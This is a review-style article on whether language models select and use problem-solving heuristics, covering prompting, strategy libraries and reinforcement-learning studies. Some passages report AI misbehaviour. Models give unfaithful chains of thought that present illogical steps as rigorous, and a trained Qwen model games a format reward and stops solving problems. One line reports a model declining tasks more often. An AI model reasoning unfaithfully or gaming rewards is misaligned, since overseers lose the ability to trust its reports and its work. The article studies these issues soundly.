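*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) gives a reason to be careful about saying that base models "know how" to backtrack, meaning to abandon a step and return to an earlier point. It reports that steering vectors for backtracking were similar whether computed from the base model or the reasoning model. Adding either vector made the reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model. The base model seems to have contained part of what backtracking requires without being able to use it to backtrack.

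### Written reasoning and actual computation

All the coding studies assume that a model's written reasoning shows something about how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both. For the river, it reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere. For the salt flat, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

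The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful when a model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but the test detects only one kind of inconsistency, so the rest of these models' reasoning may still be unfaithful. Some contradictions may also arise because different wording leads the model to recall different facts.

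Arcuschin and colleagues also found that, on hard math problems, some models used a clearly illogical step to reach a correct answer and presented that step as part of a rigorous argument. When the researchers showed the same model that step separately, it classified the step as illogical. A chain of thought can also leave out what mattered to the model's action. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes cases in which the reasoning stated nothing false, but nobody could have predicted the model's action from it.

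The main danger in studying models' heuristics is that a model may remember an answer and then write the kind of solution that usually goes with it. A model that recalls the formula n/(n + 1) for the sum in Schoenfeld's experiment could still write out the first few cases before stating it, and Song and colleagues' method would count this as exploration. They do not claim that their labels describe the model's internal process. People's spoken reasoning has a similar weakness, but a student who has never seen a problem cannot be recalling its solution.

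Steering offers a partial check because it changes the computation directly. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that adding vectors for backtracking, expressing uncertainty or testing examples made two reasoning models do these things more on 50 new tasks, and subtracting the vectors made them do so less. These behaviors therefore correspond to something inside the models that researchers can control. The result doesn't show that a particular check or example in a chain of thought helped produce the answer, which researchers could test by altering that step and seeing whether the answer changes.

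## Does telling a model to use a heuristic help?

General advice about problem solving does little to improve the accuracy of current reasoning models. Naming a strategy that suits the problem helps more, though often by only a few percentage points. A hint that helps one model can also make another less accurate.

Take the board puzzle again, in which each move replaces two numbers with their difference until one number remains. A prompt could help with it in four ways:

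- give a general instruction, such as to follow Polya's four phases
- offer a menu of strategies and let the model choose
- hint at the right strategy for this puzzle ("look for an invariant")
- supply a file of strategies drawn from earlier attempts at other problems

A hint chooses the heuristic for the model, so success after a hint is not evidence that the model can choose one itself. A general instruction or a menu leaves that choice to the model. With a strategy file, a program usually decides which notes the model sees. All four are prompts, so they can only elicit abilities the model already has.

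### General advice

Researchers wrote many general instructions for solving problems between 2022 and 2024. Chain-of-thought prompts got a model to write out intermediate steps, either by showing it worked examples or by adding a line such as "Let's think step by step". Other prompts were closer to Polya's heuristics and told the model to solve easier subproblems first, to step back and state the principle behind the question, or to recall similar problems before starting. Chain-of-thought prompts at first brought substantial gains on arithmetic, especially in larger models, according to *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026).

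Most of that gain has disappeared in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought anyway. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) lists several studies with this result. Meincke et al. (2025) found that a chain-of-thought prompt helped ordinary models, particularly older and smaller ones, but made a negligible difference to reasoning models. In Khan (2025), a chain-of-thought prompt with added constraints helped GPT-4o, but GPT-5 did worse with it than with the plain version.

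*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that worked examples significantly lowered the accuracy of reasoning models, while an instruction to think step by step brought marginal gains. The suggested reason is that adapting to the style and format of the examples distracts a model that doesn't need the help. Studies that compare a new prompting method only with worked-example prompts will therefore make it look better than it is.

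The effect can differ between models of the same generation. On a planning task in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), elaborate prompts improved GPT-5-Thinking's results but worsened those of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5-mini declined to give a solution or asked for clarification much more often with these prompts.

Přibyl and Tichá (2026), in *Using a large language model to analyse problem solving*, gave 24 school tasks in Czech to Gemini 2.5 Pro, first without instructions and then, in a new conversation, with a prompt that set out Polya's phases and stressed checking the result. The model answered every task correctly both times, but the number of answers that included an explicit check rose from 7 to 24. Without the prompt, it checked four of the six algebra tasks, for example by substituting x = 12 back into 3x − 7 = 2x + 5, but none of the six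 geometric constructions. This fits the earlier finding that models check less when they cannot simply recompute an answer.

Since every answer was already right, the experiment can't show whether the extra checks would catch mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it writes its answer, so it may have checked some results without showing those checks.

### A procedure for each type of problem

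More specific instructions seem to help some models. Li, Kargupta and colleagues compared the reasoning of models and people, and examined the order of steps in correct and incorrect solutions. Correct solutions tended to start by picking out the relevant features of the problem. Models most often started building a solution straight away, doing so in 36% of algorithmic problems and 45% of diagnostic problems.

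The researchers turned the successful orders into instructions, one set for each of 11 types of problem, and put them before the problem text. For a dilemma, the model had to identify which values conflict, think of ways to resolve the conflict and then work out what would follow from each. They tested 15 open-weight models on 50 problems of each type. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the five weakest, five middle and five strongest models.

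| Type of problem | Weakest | Middling | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | −3.6 | +3.2 | +1.2 |
| Story | −1.2 | +9.2 | +7.2 |
| Ill-structured (case analysis, design, dilemmas) | +0.8 | +2.7 | +9.7 |
| Dilemmas alone | +3.2 | +8.0 | +18.8 |
| All 11 types | −3.6 | +1.0 | +5.3 |

The main result, a 9.7-point gain for the strongest models, comes from dilemmas and case analyses, not mathematics. These tasks have no answer that a program can check, so GPT-4.1 graded each response by comparing it with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also written the final wording of the instructions, so guided answers may have scored higher partly because they set out the problem the way Claude would.

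The results closest to mathematics are mixed. The strongest models showed no clear gain on algorithmic problems (1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.6). The gain on story problems is more promising, at 7.2 points with a standard error of 2.9. In both cases, another model had already identified the type of problem, which determined the instructions given. Schema-based instruction for pupils is similar, except that the pupils learn to recognise the type themselves.

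Li, Kargupta and colleagues think the weaker models lost accuracy because following a plan while solving a problem is itself demanding. That would explain why DeepScaleR-1.5B, one of the smallest models, lost 13.1 points overall. But another model in the weakest group, Hermes-3-Llama-3-8B, gained 21.3 points on ill-structured problems and lost 22.7 on well-structured ones, so general ability can't fully explain the results.

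### Choosing from a menu

A prompt can give the model a menu of strategies without saying which one to use. *p1* (2026), on automatic prompt improvement, gives an example written for competition mathematics. This prompt tells the model to identify the type of problem, prefer elegant methods to brute force and use known techniques such as symmetry, invariants and extremal principles (looking at the largest or smallest case). It also demands precision and a final check, so we can't tell from its score what the menu contributed.

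*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested something close to a menu of strategies written by the model itself. A GPT model attempted 80 competition problems twice, once when asked for a single solution and once when asked for several strategies. It solved 75 problems both times, two only with the first prompt and three only with the second. The second prompt should have had an advantage, because only one of the strategies had to be correct. But the model solved 77 problems with the first prompt, which left little room for improvement, so the result is weak evidence of how the prompts compare on problems that are hard for the model.

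*Heuristic Classification of Thoughts Prompting (HCoT)* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a much narrower menu. Experts on the task first list the possible kinds of solution. The model then describes the problem in general terms, matches it to one of these kinds and works out the details. On two sets of puzzles that ask for the rule behind some examples, this did better than chain-of-thought prompts and Tree of Thoughts, where a model generates several possible next steps and keeps the best. In the 24 Game, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, it was about as accurate as Tree of Thoughts and used far fewer tokens. Much of its advantage probably comes from the list, which is tailored to the task. A general menu of Polya's strategies would narrow the choice far less.

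Song and colleagues used a general menu of heuristics during training, where the model had to choose one and explain why it applied.

### The same heuristic for every problem

*The 80-Year Blind Spot* (S. Anand, 2026) reports an informal test, run in March 2026 for $1.71, in which models were given a heuristic chosen without looking at the problem instead of choosing their own. Three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4-nano) worked on problems from the hardest level of the MATH collection, 20 from each of seven topics. They worked first without advice and then with each of 15 heuristics in turn, for 6,747 runs in all.

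The effect of a heuristic depended on the model, and 12 of the 15 helped Gemini and hurt GPT, or the reverse. GPT did worse on average, and the worst heuristic lowered its score by 10 points. Gemini gained up to 6 points, and Haiku's results hardly changed. Telling GPT to introduce an auxiliary element cut its geometry score from 55% to 30%, while the same advice raised Haiku's by 14 points. The most reliable heuristic was dividing a problem into cases, which helped all three models on counting and probability.

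Most of these differences could be noise. Anand treats differences below 11 points overall, or 17 points within a topic, as at most a sign of a possible effect. By that rule, none of the average effects on a single model is reliable. The drop in GPT's geometry score exceeds the 17-point threshold, but it amounts to five problems out of 20 and is the most striking result among 315 combinations of model, heuristic and topic. With that many combinations, a few large differences would be unsurprising.

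Anand considers the pattern by topic the strongest finding. Fourteen of the 15 heuristics helped on prealgebra, and 14 hurt on each of number theory, intermediate algebra and precalculus. If the advice had no effect and the 15 results for a topic were independent, the chance of such agreement would be below 1 in 1,000. But the results were not independent, because Anand compared all 15 heuristics with the same runs without advice. If the models happened to do well on a topic in those runs, almost every heuristic would look harmful there.

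The test is still a reason to be careful about telling a model to use a particular strategy whatever the problem. A model that already solves about 90% of number theory problems has little to gain from being told to work backwards, and it may do so when the strategy doesn't fit. Anand also claims that nobody had tested Polya's heuristics before, but Schoenfeld had done so in an experiment, and many classroom studies have followed.

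### A hint that fits the problem

*Off-Context GRPO* (2026) uses hints only in training and places them on a five-level scale, from a comment on a failed attempt to a paraphrase of the whole solution. Naming a strategy falls in the middle.

In the best-known case, Huang and Yang (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, then repeatedly look for errors and revise (*Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*). It solved five, but for two of those the researchers' prompt also included a sentence suggesting a method.

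For Problem 1, the sentence was "Let us try to solve the problem by induction." In this problem, a line is "sunny" if it is not horizontal, vertical or parallel to the line x + y = 0. For a whole number n ≥ 3, n different lines must together pass through every point (a, b) where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b ≤ n + 1. How many of the lines can be sunny?

The letter n is the same visible cue that Schoenfeld's students learned to look for, but induction still needs a way to get from n lines to n − 1. The points form a triangle with n points on each side and 3n − 3 on its border. A line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two border points, so n such lines cover at most 2n of them. If n is 4 or more, 3n − 3 is greater than 2n, so at least one line must run along a side. That line is not sunny, and removing it leaves the same problem with n − 1 lines. Repeating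 this step reduces the problem to n = 3, where checking the cases shows that 0, 1 or 3 lines can be sunny. Adding side lines back gives the same three values for every larger n. The model got the method from the hint but had to find the argument about the border itself.

Problem 2 is about two intersecting circles, and the hint was to use analytic geometry, which means working with coordinates. The model's first attempt was almost right, apart from small calculation errors that the checking step caught.

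Huang and Yang argued that these methods are so general that any thorough search would try them, so the hints only saved computing. When they later removed the two sentences and changed nothing else, Gemini still solved both problems but used more computing. Grok-4 and GPT-5 also solved the same five problems without hints. These results are good evidence that Gemini didn't need the hints, although Huang and Yang do not say how much computing the hints saved.

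A formula from Lin and colleagues shows why a hint could save many attempts. If a share p of a model's ideas is workable, the chance that k independent ideas all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. If one idea in 20 is workable, 20 ideas all fail about 36% of the time. If a hint makes half of the ideas workable, five ideas all fail only about 3% of the time. When p is close to zero, no realistic number of attempts will be enough, so in practice the hint would decide whether the model solves the problem. Induction and coordinates are standard methods, so the olympiad runs do not show what happens when the right strategy is unusual.

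### Why correct hints fail

A hint can fail to help even when it names a strategy that solves the problem. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, using 4,895 competition problems, each with one solution by a person and one by a model. They extracted the strategies from each solution, usually three to five, and sorted them into 30 types. Then they gave two small reasoning models one strategy at a time as a hint and counted correct answers.

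The strategies that appeared most often in solutions did not always work best as hints. Hints to divide a problem into cases or set up coordinates often worked better when they came from a model's solution. Hints about similar triangles or prime factors worked better when they came from a person's solution, although models seldom use those strategies themselves. Two hints that name the same strategy can therefore have different effects, perhaps because one spells out steps that the other leaves implicit. Schoenfeld criticized Polya's list of heuristics for leaving such steps implicit.

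In a further analysis, hints from people mainly prevented errors in the structure of a solution, such as a missing case, while hints from models mainly prevented algebra mistakes. The human hints helped most in geometry and combinatorics, where a good idea can greatly shorten the work.

Several hints can help where one does not. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) collects thousands of puzzles written by people. Its pilot set has 255 puzzles, 40 of which came with hints from the puzzle's writer. Without the hints, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 10.5 points lower on those 40 puzzles and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 15 points lower, a difference of about four and six puzzles. Nearly all of the drop came on puzzles with two or more hints. Scores on the other 215 puzzles, which never had hints, changed by at most 1.4 points between runs, so the overall effect is probably real. But the writers knew the answers, so their hints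 may reveal part of a solution as well as a strategy.

The opening of a worked solution is another kind of hint. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models the first 10%, 20% and so on of a solution, with the final answer removed. On grade-school word problems and on very hard exam questions, accuracy changed little until the models had seen most of the solution. The opening often reveals the approach, so we would expect it to help more if choosing an approach were the main difficulty. However, many of these models were small and probably couldn't have finished the solution even with the right approach.

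*Hint Tuning* (2026) found more benefit from small hints. It gave an ordinary model pieces of a reasoning model's chain of thought. The ordinary model solved 36 to 50% of the problems without help and another 23 to 33% after seeing a few pieces, mostly from the early part of the chain. On about 70% of the problems, the model could succeed with one amount of text but fail with more. This may mean that a few key steps matter most and the rest distracts. It could also reflect luck, because a model that retries a problem at each hint length gets many chances to solve it.

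### Strategy files

An AI system can write its own hints instead of relying on a person for them. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes stored cases, which record what happened, from stored strategies, which record general lessons about how to act. It also describes skills, which are more concrete instructions for carrying out an action. A strategy file might contain a short rule, a sequence of steps or a pattern for a whole type of task. In one of the survey's examples, a system extracted routines from past work on websites, and reusing them raised its success rate and reduced the number of steps without changing the model's weights.

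In the usual method, the system first collects several attempts at a problem, each labeled as a success or a failure. A model then compares them and writes down a lesson. When a new problem arrives, a program finds lessons that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt.

Most of the difficulty is in the second stage. *Memory as Belief* (2026) instructs the model to write a rule that would help with similar problems, and forbids final answers and vague advice. If every attempt failed, the model may record only a mistake to avoid or a check to perform. For the board puzzle, "the last number is odd" would be a bad lesson because it gives the answer, and "think carefully about the moves" would be too vague. "If each move replaces two numbers with one, test whether the sum can change from odd to even" would be acceptable. It would help with the version with 1998 numbers, but not with Sue's polynomials.

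Systems differ in how they store and use these lessons. *Experience-Guided Adaptation of Inference-Time Reasoning Strategies* (2025) stores only the best strategy found so far for each task. *AdaMEM* (2026) uses past attempts to write a new strategy for each situation, and notes any uncertainty if the attempts disagree. For competition problems, *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026) puts the retrieved strategies before the problem and tells the model to "use them if they are helpful".

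Liang and colleagues ran the most informative test on competition mathematics. They built a library of strategies from their collection of problems and tested them as hints on the model they wanted to help. If a hint led to s correct answers in T attempts, they estimated its chance of success as (s + 1)/(T + 2), which keeps a lucky result in a few attempts from counting too much. Four successes in five attempts give 5/7, or about 71%. They then trained a separate small model to predict this chance for new problems, and gave the model they wanted to help up to five of the most promising strategies.

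The table shows the percentage of problems Qwen3-14B solved in an average run. AIME is an American competition with 30 problems a year, and Apex is a set of much harder problems.

| Help given | Held-out problems from the collection | AIME 2025 | Apex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 70.7 | 11.0 |
| One worked example | 67.6 | 70.3 | 11.4 |
| Strategies from models' solutions | 68.2 | 72.0 | 12.7 |
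| Strategies from people's solutions | 69.4 | 72.7 | 13.5 |
| Strategies with the best predicted success | 70.2 | 74.7 | 14.7 |

The gains are consistent but small. On AIME, the model solved about one more problem out of 30 with the best method than it did alone, and the smaller Qwen3-8B solved about two more. The worked example made almost no difference.

How the program chose strategies mattered more than having a library of them. When it chose strategies whose text resembled the problem, Qwen3-14B scored between 69.0 and 71.0 on AIME, compared with 70.7 without help. When the researchers removed the search for strategies that had worked on related problems, Qwen3-8B fell back to its unaided score of 67.3. Similar wording is therefore a poor guide to whether a strategy will work. In the same way, students who group problems by subject often miss that problems from different subjects can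 need the same method.

The system as a whole learned something about when to use each strategy, which is what Schoenfeld taught his calculus students. But that knowledge is in the separate model that ranks the strategies. Without the library, Qwen would solve problems as it did before.

Stored lessons can also make a system worse, a problem that *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) tries to fix. It instructs a model to identify the key decisions in a successful attempt, with evidence that each was necessary, and to state when each lesson applies and when it does not. These conditions are especially useful for heuristics such as "calculate the first few cases", which suits a sum with n terms but wastes time on Schoenfeld's problem about the roots of polynomials.

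## Can heuristics be trained into a model?

Training can make a model use a strategy it seldom used before, even when it isn't reminded to during the test. In the clearest experiment, 1,000 short examples of trying, checking and starting over roughly doubled the score a small model reached after reinforcement learning. There is less evidence that training can teach a model a strategy it lacked entirely, and most of the gains are on problems similar to those practised in training.

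Researchers have mainly fine-tuned models on texts that show a strategy in use, primed them with such texts before reinforcement learning, or put instructions about strategies into the prompt during reinforcement learning and removed them afterwards. Some have also trained models to write their own strategies.

### Fine-tuning on Polya's four phases

In *Llama-Polya*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took Polya's advice most literally. They had GPT-4o write about 32,000 samples of tutoring dialogue on grade-school word problems, in which a teacher helps a pupil through one or more of Polya's phases. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to produce the teacher's lines.

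The researchers tested several versions of the model in conversations of 10 to 20 turns. They labelled the model's turns with Polya's phases or as errors, such as when it skipped the phases and gave away the answer.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Understand | Plan | Carry out | Look back | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instruction-following | 21.9% | 7.8% | 12.9% | 16.5% | 41.0% |
| Polya dialogues | 31.0% | 18.9% | 26.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% |
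| Mathematical reasoning data only | 28.5% | 17.9% | 29.8% | 23.2% | 0.4% |

The last two rows hardly differ, so the Polya dialogues may have added little to what ordinary mathematical training provides. A version trained on the mathematical data and then on the dialogues made many errors, probably because the second round of training overwrote part of the first. Six specialists in mathematics education liked the model's encouraging tone and its prompts for pupils to monitor their own work. They gave it only about 3 out of 5 for explaining why an answer was right or wrong, and noted that it left some misconceptions uncorrected.

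The model is meant for tutoring, and Lee and colleagues did not test how well it solves problems. A model that asks a pupil whether a total makes sense may not check its own totals. The study therefore shows that fine-tuning can teach a model to ask Polya's questions, but not that the questions help the model solve problems.

### Priming a model before reinforcement learning

A strategy has to appear in some successful attempts before reinforcement learning can make it more common. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested whether this explains why some models gain much more than others from the same training.

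Gandhi and colleagues used Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four given numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing to reach a target. They chose it partly because it needs little mathematical knowledge. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A player could find it by working backwards. Since 32 is 4 × 8, the other three numbers have to make 8. A player could also try one combination after another. There are at most 7,680 ways to combine four numbers (24 orders, 64 choices of operations and 5 ways to place the brackets), and many of them are equivalent.

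Two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, were trained in the same way for 250 steps. Both started with low scores. After about 30 steps, Qwen began to write much longer answers and its accuracy rose. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in the models' answers: checking a result, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, a far larger model that rarely backtracked. This suggests that Llama improved less because it used these behaviours less before training, but Qwen and Llama also differ in many other ways.

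The researchers tested this explanation directly by changing Llama's behaviour and repeating the training. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve 1,200 Countdown games using only the behaviours they specified. One set of solutions showed backtracking alone, three combined it with one other behaviour, and one showed all four. For each set, they fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 solutions, kept 200 for evaluation, and ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

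| What Llama saw before reinforcement learning | Score on Countdown afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 30% |
| Solutions showing all four behaviours | About the same as Qwen or better |
| Only wrong solutions showing all four behaviours | The same as with right solutions |
| Empty chains of thought | 30–35% |
| Chains of filler text of the same length | 30–35% |

The filler-text result shows that Llama needed more than practice at writing longer answers. Priming with empty chains of thought even harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviours it had used before.

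More surprisingly, wrong solutions worked as well as right ones. A wrong solution to a Countdown game still shows someone trying a combination, seeing that it misses the target and trying another. Priming only had to make this behavior common enough for reinforcement learning to reward it when it succeeded. A model trained mostly on polished solutions has had little chance to learn it.

When Llama had been primed with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning also strengthened backtracking and checking and weakened subgoals and working backwards. But the weakened behaviours survived when the priming set combined them only with backtracking. Backtracking and checking are forms of control in Schoenfeld's sense, while subgoals and working backwards are closer to Polya's heuristics. This pattern may reflect Countdown, where quick trial and error works well, more than mathematics in general.

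In a further experiment, Gandhi and colleagues took examples from mathematical web text instead of Countdown. They searched 200,000 documents and found that backtracking and checking were rare even there. They then built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one from documents that showed the four behaviours and one from documents that showed hardly any. Llama improved as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning on Countdown after further pretraining on the first set, but improved little after pretraining on the second.

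This suggests that a model can learn a general habit from mathematical writing and use it in a game. But a larger Qwen model had rewritten both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, and had been told to include the behaviours in the first set. Llama may therefore have learned partly from the style of Qwen, the model family whose performance it was meant to match.

Chen, Li and Niu (2025), in *rSIM*, report a similar pattern in even smaller models. They searched for keywords that signal strategies such as checking or splitting up a problem, and found none in the answers of Qwen2.5-0.5B. During reinforcement learning on competition mathematics, its reward rose to about 0.3 and then fell to zero. Models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights used some strategies from the start and improved. However, the smallest model is worse at everything, so this is much weaker evidence than the priming experiment,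 which changed one model's habits and nothing else about it.

Gandhi and colleagues provide the best evidence that showing a strategy to a model can change what it later learns. But both the reinforcement learning and the final test used Countdown, so the experiment provides little evidence about unfamiliar problems, and Sweller could reasonably call it practice on one type of problem.

### Strategy instructions during training only

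Song and colleagues, who sorted heuristics into eleven families, also put their list into a training prompt, citing Schoenfeld's 1979 experiment as motivation. Their test is stricter than Schoenfeld's in one respect, because his students kept the list of strategies during the posttest and the models did not.

The experiment used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts the same problem several times and training favours the attempts that did better than the group's average. In one version, Plan-GRPO, the prompt told the model to state its goal and subgoals and then carry out the plan. In the other, heuristic-augmented Plan-GRPO (HA-Plan-GRPO), the model also received the eleven families of heuristics. Before each major step it had to choose one, explain why it applied and use it. The prompt also told the model not to treat the list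 as a checklist.

Both versions trained for 200 steps on the same problems from the MATH training set, with the same rewards and four attempts per problem. In testing, every model received the same ordinary prompt, with no plan or list, and made 16 attempts at each problem. Avg@16 is the average share of correct attempts, and Pass@16 is the share of problems solved at least once. The table gives averages over five test sets, three of them from MATH-Perturb, the collection of reworded competition problems.

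| Model | Measure | Untrained | Planning only | Planning with heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Llama-8B | Avg@16 | 46.9 | 42.8 | 49.8 |
| | Pass@16 | 69.1 | 69.7 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Avg@16 | 30.0 | 33.6 | 34.7 |
| | Pass@16 | 61.9 | 62.7 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | Avg@16 | 63.3 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| | Pass@16 | 81.5 | 81.7 | 82.1 |

The list of heuristics raised Avg@16 by 1.1 to 7.0 points over planning alone. The 7-point gain, for DeepSeek-Distill-Llama-8B, is misleading because planning alone had made that model worse. Its gain over the untrained model was 2.9 points. The model already wrote long chains of thought, and training capped its answers at 2,048 tokens, so a compulsory plan may have interfered with its reasoning. Song and colleagues did not report a version trained with an ordinary prompt and no plan, which would have shown whether the heuristics helped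 or only offset the harm from planning.

Results also varied a lot between training runs. Song and colleagues ran each training three times with different random seeds. On the simple variations of the MATH problems, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 76.9% after training with planning alone, with a standard deviation of 12.3 points. After training with planning and heuristics, it averaged 78.0%, with a standard deviation of 3.9. The planning-alone runs could, for example, have scored roughly 84%, 84% and 63%. In that case, two of the three did better than the average run with heuristics.

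Runs with the list varied less in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and test set, which may be the more interesting result. Three runs are too few to measure a spread well, but the list may have helped mainly by preventing bad runs. Song and colleagues also count 14 improvements in the 15 comparisons of Avg@16. This is weaker evidence than 15 independent comparisons would give, because one bad run lowers a model's scores on several test sets at once.

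The hard variations, which need a different method from the original problem, come closest to testing whether a model picks a strategy unprompted on an unfamiliar problem. On these, the models trained with heuristics made small gains of 1.1, 2.4 and 1.8 points over the untrained models.

One pair of solutions shows what the training may have changed. The task is to find the probability that three different whole numbers chosen at random from 1 to 6 can be the sides of a triangle. The model trained with planning alone checked all 20 possible triples, wrongly accepted 2, 3 and 5, and answered 8/20. The model trained with heuristics counted the triples that fail, grouped by their largest side. It found 1, 2, 4 and 6 failing triples for largest sides of 3, 4, 5 and 6 respectively, 13 in total, which gives the correct answer of 7/20. Dividing the problem into cases made it easier to organise,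 but checking all 20 triples would also have worked if the other model had not made a mistake on one sum.

Only the prompt with the list of heuristics told the model to justify every major step, and doing so might help regardless of what the list contains. Testing a prompt with an irrelevant list, or with only the request for justifications, would show how much Polya's strategies contributed.

### Comparing training prompts

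Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, compared five prompts during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Each prompt told Qwen2.5-7B to do one thing before answering. The table compares using each prompt only in testing with using it in both training and testing. Before reinforcement learning and without any of these prompts, the model scored 55.6% on MATH and averaged 40.6% across five tests (three in mathematics, one in programming and one in science).

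| Instruction | MATH, prompt only | MATH, after training | Average, prompt only | Average, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step | 56.0 | 73.2 | 39.3 | 47.0 |
| Make a plan | 51.2 | 69.6 | 37.9 | 45.6 |
| Write code | 51.4 | 66.2 | 37.5 | 46.6 |
| Recall relevant knowledge | 59.6 | 71.0 | 40.2 | 44.0 |
| List relevant examples | 56.8 | 71.2 | 26.1 | 47.6 |

When Taveekitworachai and colleagues used the prompts only at test time, every prompt lowered the average score, but every version they trained beat the untrained model. Listing relevant examples, which resembles Polya's advice to recall a related problem, gave the highest average. It led ordinary step-by-step reasoning by only 0.6 points, and step-by-step reasoning did better on MATH. They ran each test once, and one test has only 30 problems, so such a small lead is weak evidence that listing examples works better.

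The instructions did affect how the trained models worked. The model trained to plan wrote more plans, and the model trained to recall knowledge stated more definitions and formulas. But the model trained to list examples did so less than the others, and the one trained to write code sometimes wrote only a comment that the problem needed no code. Taveekitworachai and colleagues also counted the four behaviours from Gandhi and colleagues' study and found that the counts did not correspond to accuracy. A behaviour that was decisive in Countdown may therefore be a poor measure of progress on other tasks.

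The study cannot show whether a model would use its strategy unprompted, because the researchers tested each model with the prompt used in its training. The study also shows how easily this kind of training can go wrong. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for following the required format. Qwen2.5-3B, trained to plan, learned to produce the format and stopped trying to solve the problems. Its score on MATH fell from 49.4% to zero.

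### Hints that training is meant to make unnecessary

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, because no attempt scores higher than the others. A suitable hint makes this much less likely, so the model can learn from more problems.

The hints can vary in detail. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model use the solution to each training problem to write three hints. One only points to the key concept or approach, another gives more direction, and the most detailed still leaves the model to finish the solution. None may reveal the answer.

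*H²R* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with hints and tested it without them. The model solved 18 of 46 test problems (39.1%), compared with 14 (30.4%) after the same training without hints. Training with hints also did better than fine-tuning on the same 105 problems, even though the fine-tuning used better hints. The comparison with fine-tuning is useful, but the test is small.

Success with a hint can also be misleading. Suppose a model has to prove the four-variable inequality that Schoenfeld gave his students. If the hint is to try fewer variables, the model still has to find the one-variable version and prove it, and it might have done so on another attempt without the hint. If the hint is that (x − 1)² is never negative, the model may copy this key step into its proof without learning how to find it.

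*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a way to tell these cases apart. After the model solves a problem with a hint, the training program checks how likely the model would have been to write the same solution without it. If the solution is still fairly likely, rewarding it should help the model at the test. If it becomes very unlikely, the hint was probably a shortcut. The researchers also train a hint writer alongside the solver to prefer hints that lead to solutions the solver could still write without them. Polya similarly wanted teachers to give students enough help to make progress but leave them a fair share of the work.

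### Models that write strategies for themselves

In *RLAD*, Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write short descriptions of useful ideas for a problem and another to solve the problem with them. One description was for a 2025 AIME problem about the probability that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 has a least common multiple of 2025. It suggested writing each divisor in terms of its prime exponents, so that the condition on the least common multiple becomes a separate condition for each prime.

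With this idea, the rest is counting. Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², it has 15 divisors, which form 32,768 subsets. A subset qualifies if at least one member is a multiple of 3⁴ and at least one is a multiple of 5². There are 4,096 subsets with no multiple of 3⁴, 1,024 with no multiple of 5², and 256 with neither. This leaves 32,768 − 4,096 − 1,024 + 256 = 27,904, so the probability is 109/128. The description is much more specific than "work backwards", but it would also help with other problems about common multiples and divisors.

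Qu and colleagues first had a stronger model summarise several attempts at each problem, then fine-tuned the writer on the resulting descriptions that helped another model. Next, they used reinforcement learning to reward the writer for descriptions that helped the solver succeed without containing the answer. The solver earned rewards only for correct answers it reached with a description.

The table shows the percentage solved by Qwen3-1.7B, the solver. The column for ordinary reinforcement learning refers to training without descriptions.

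| Test | Untrained | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RLAD, no description at the test | RLAD, with a description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 33.8 | 37.9 | 38.0 | 42.5 |
| Hard competition problems | 20.2 | 21.7 | 23.5 | 24.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.4 |

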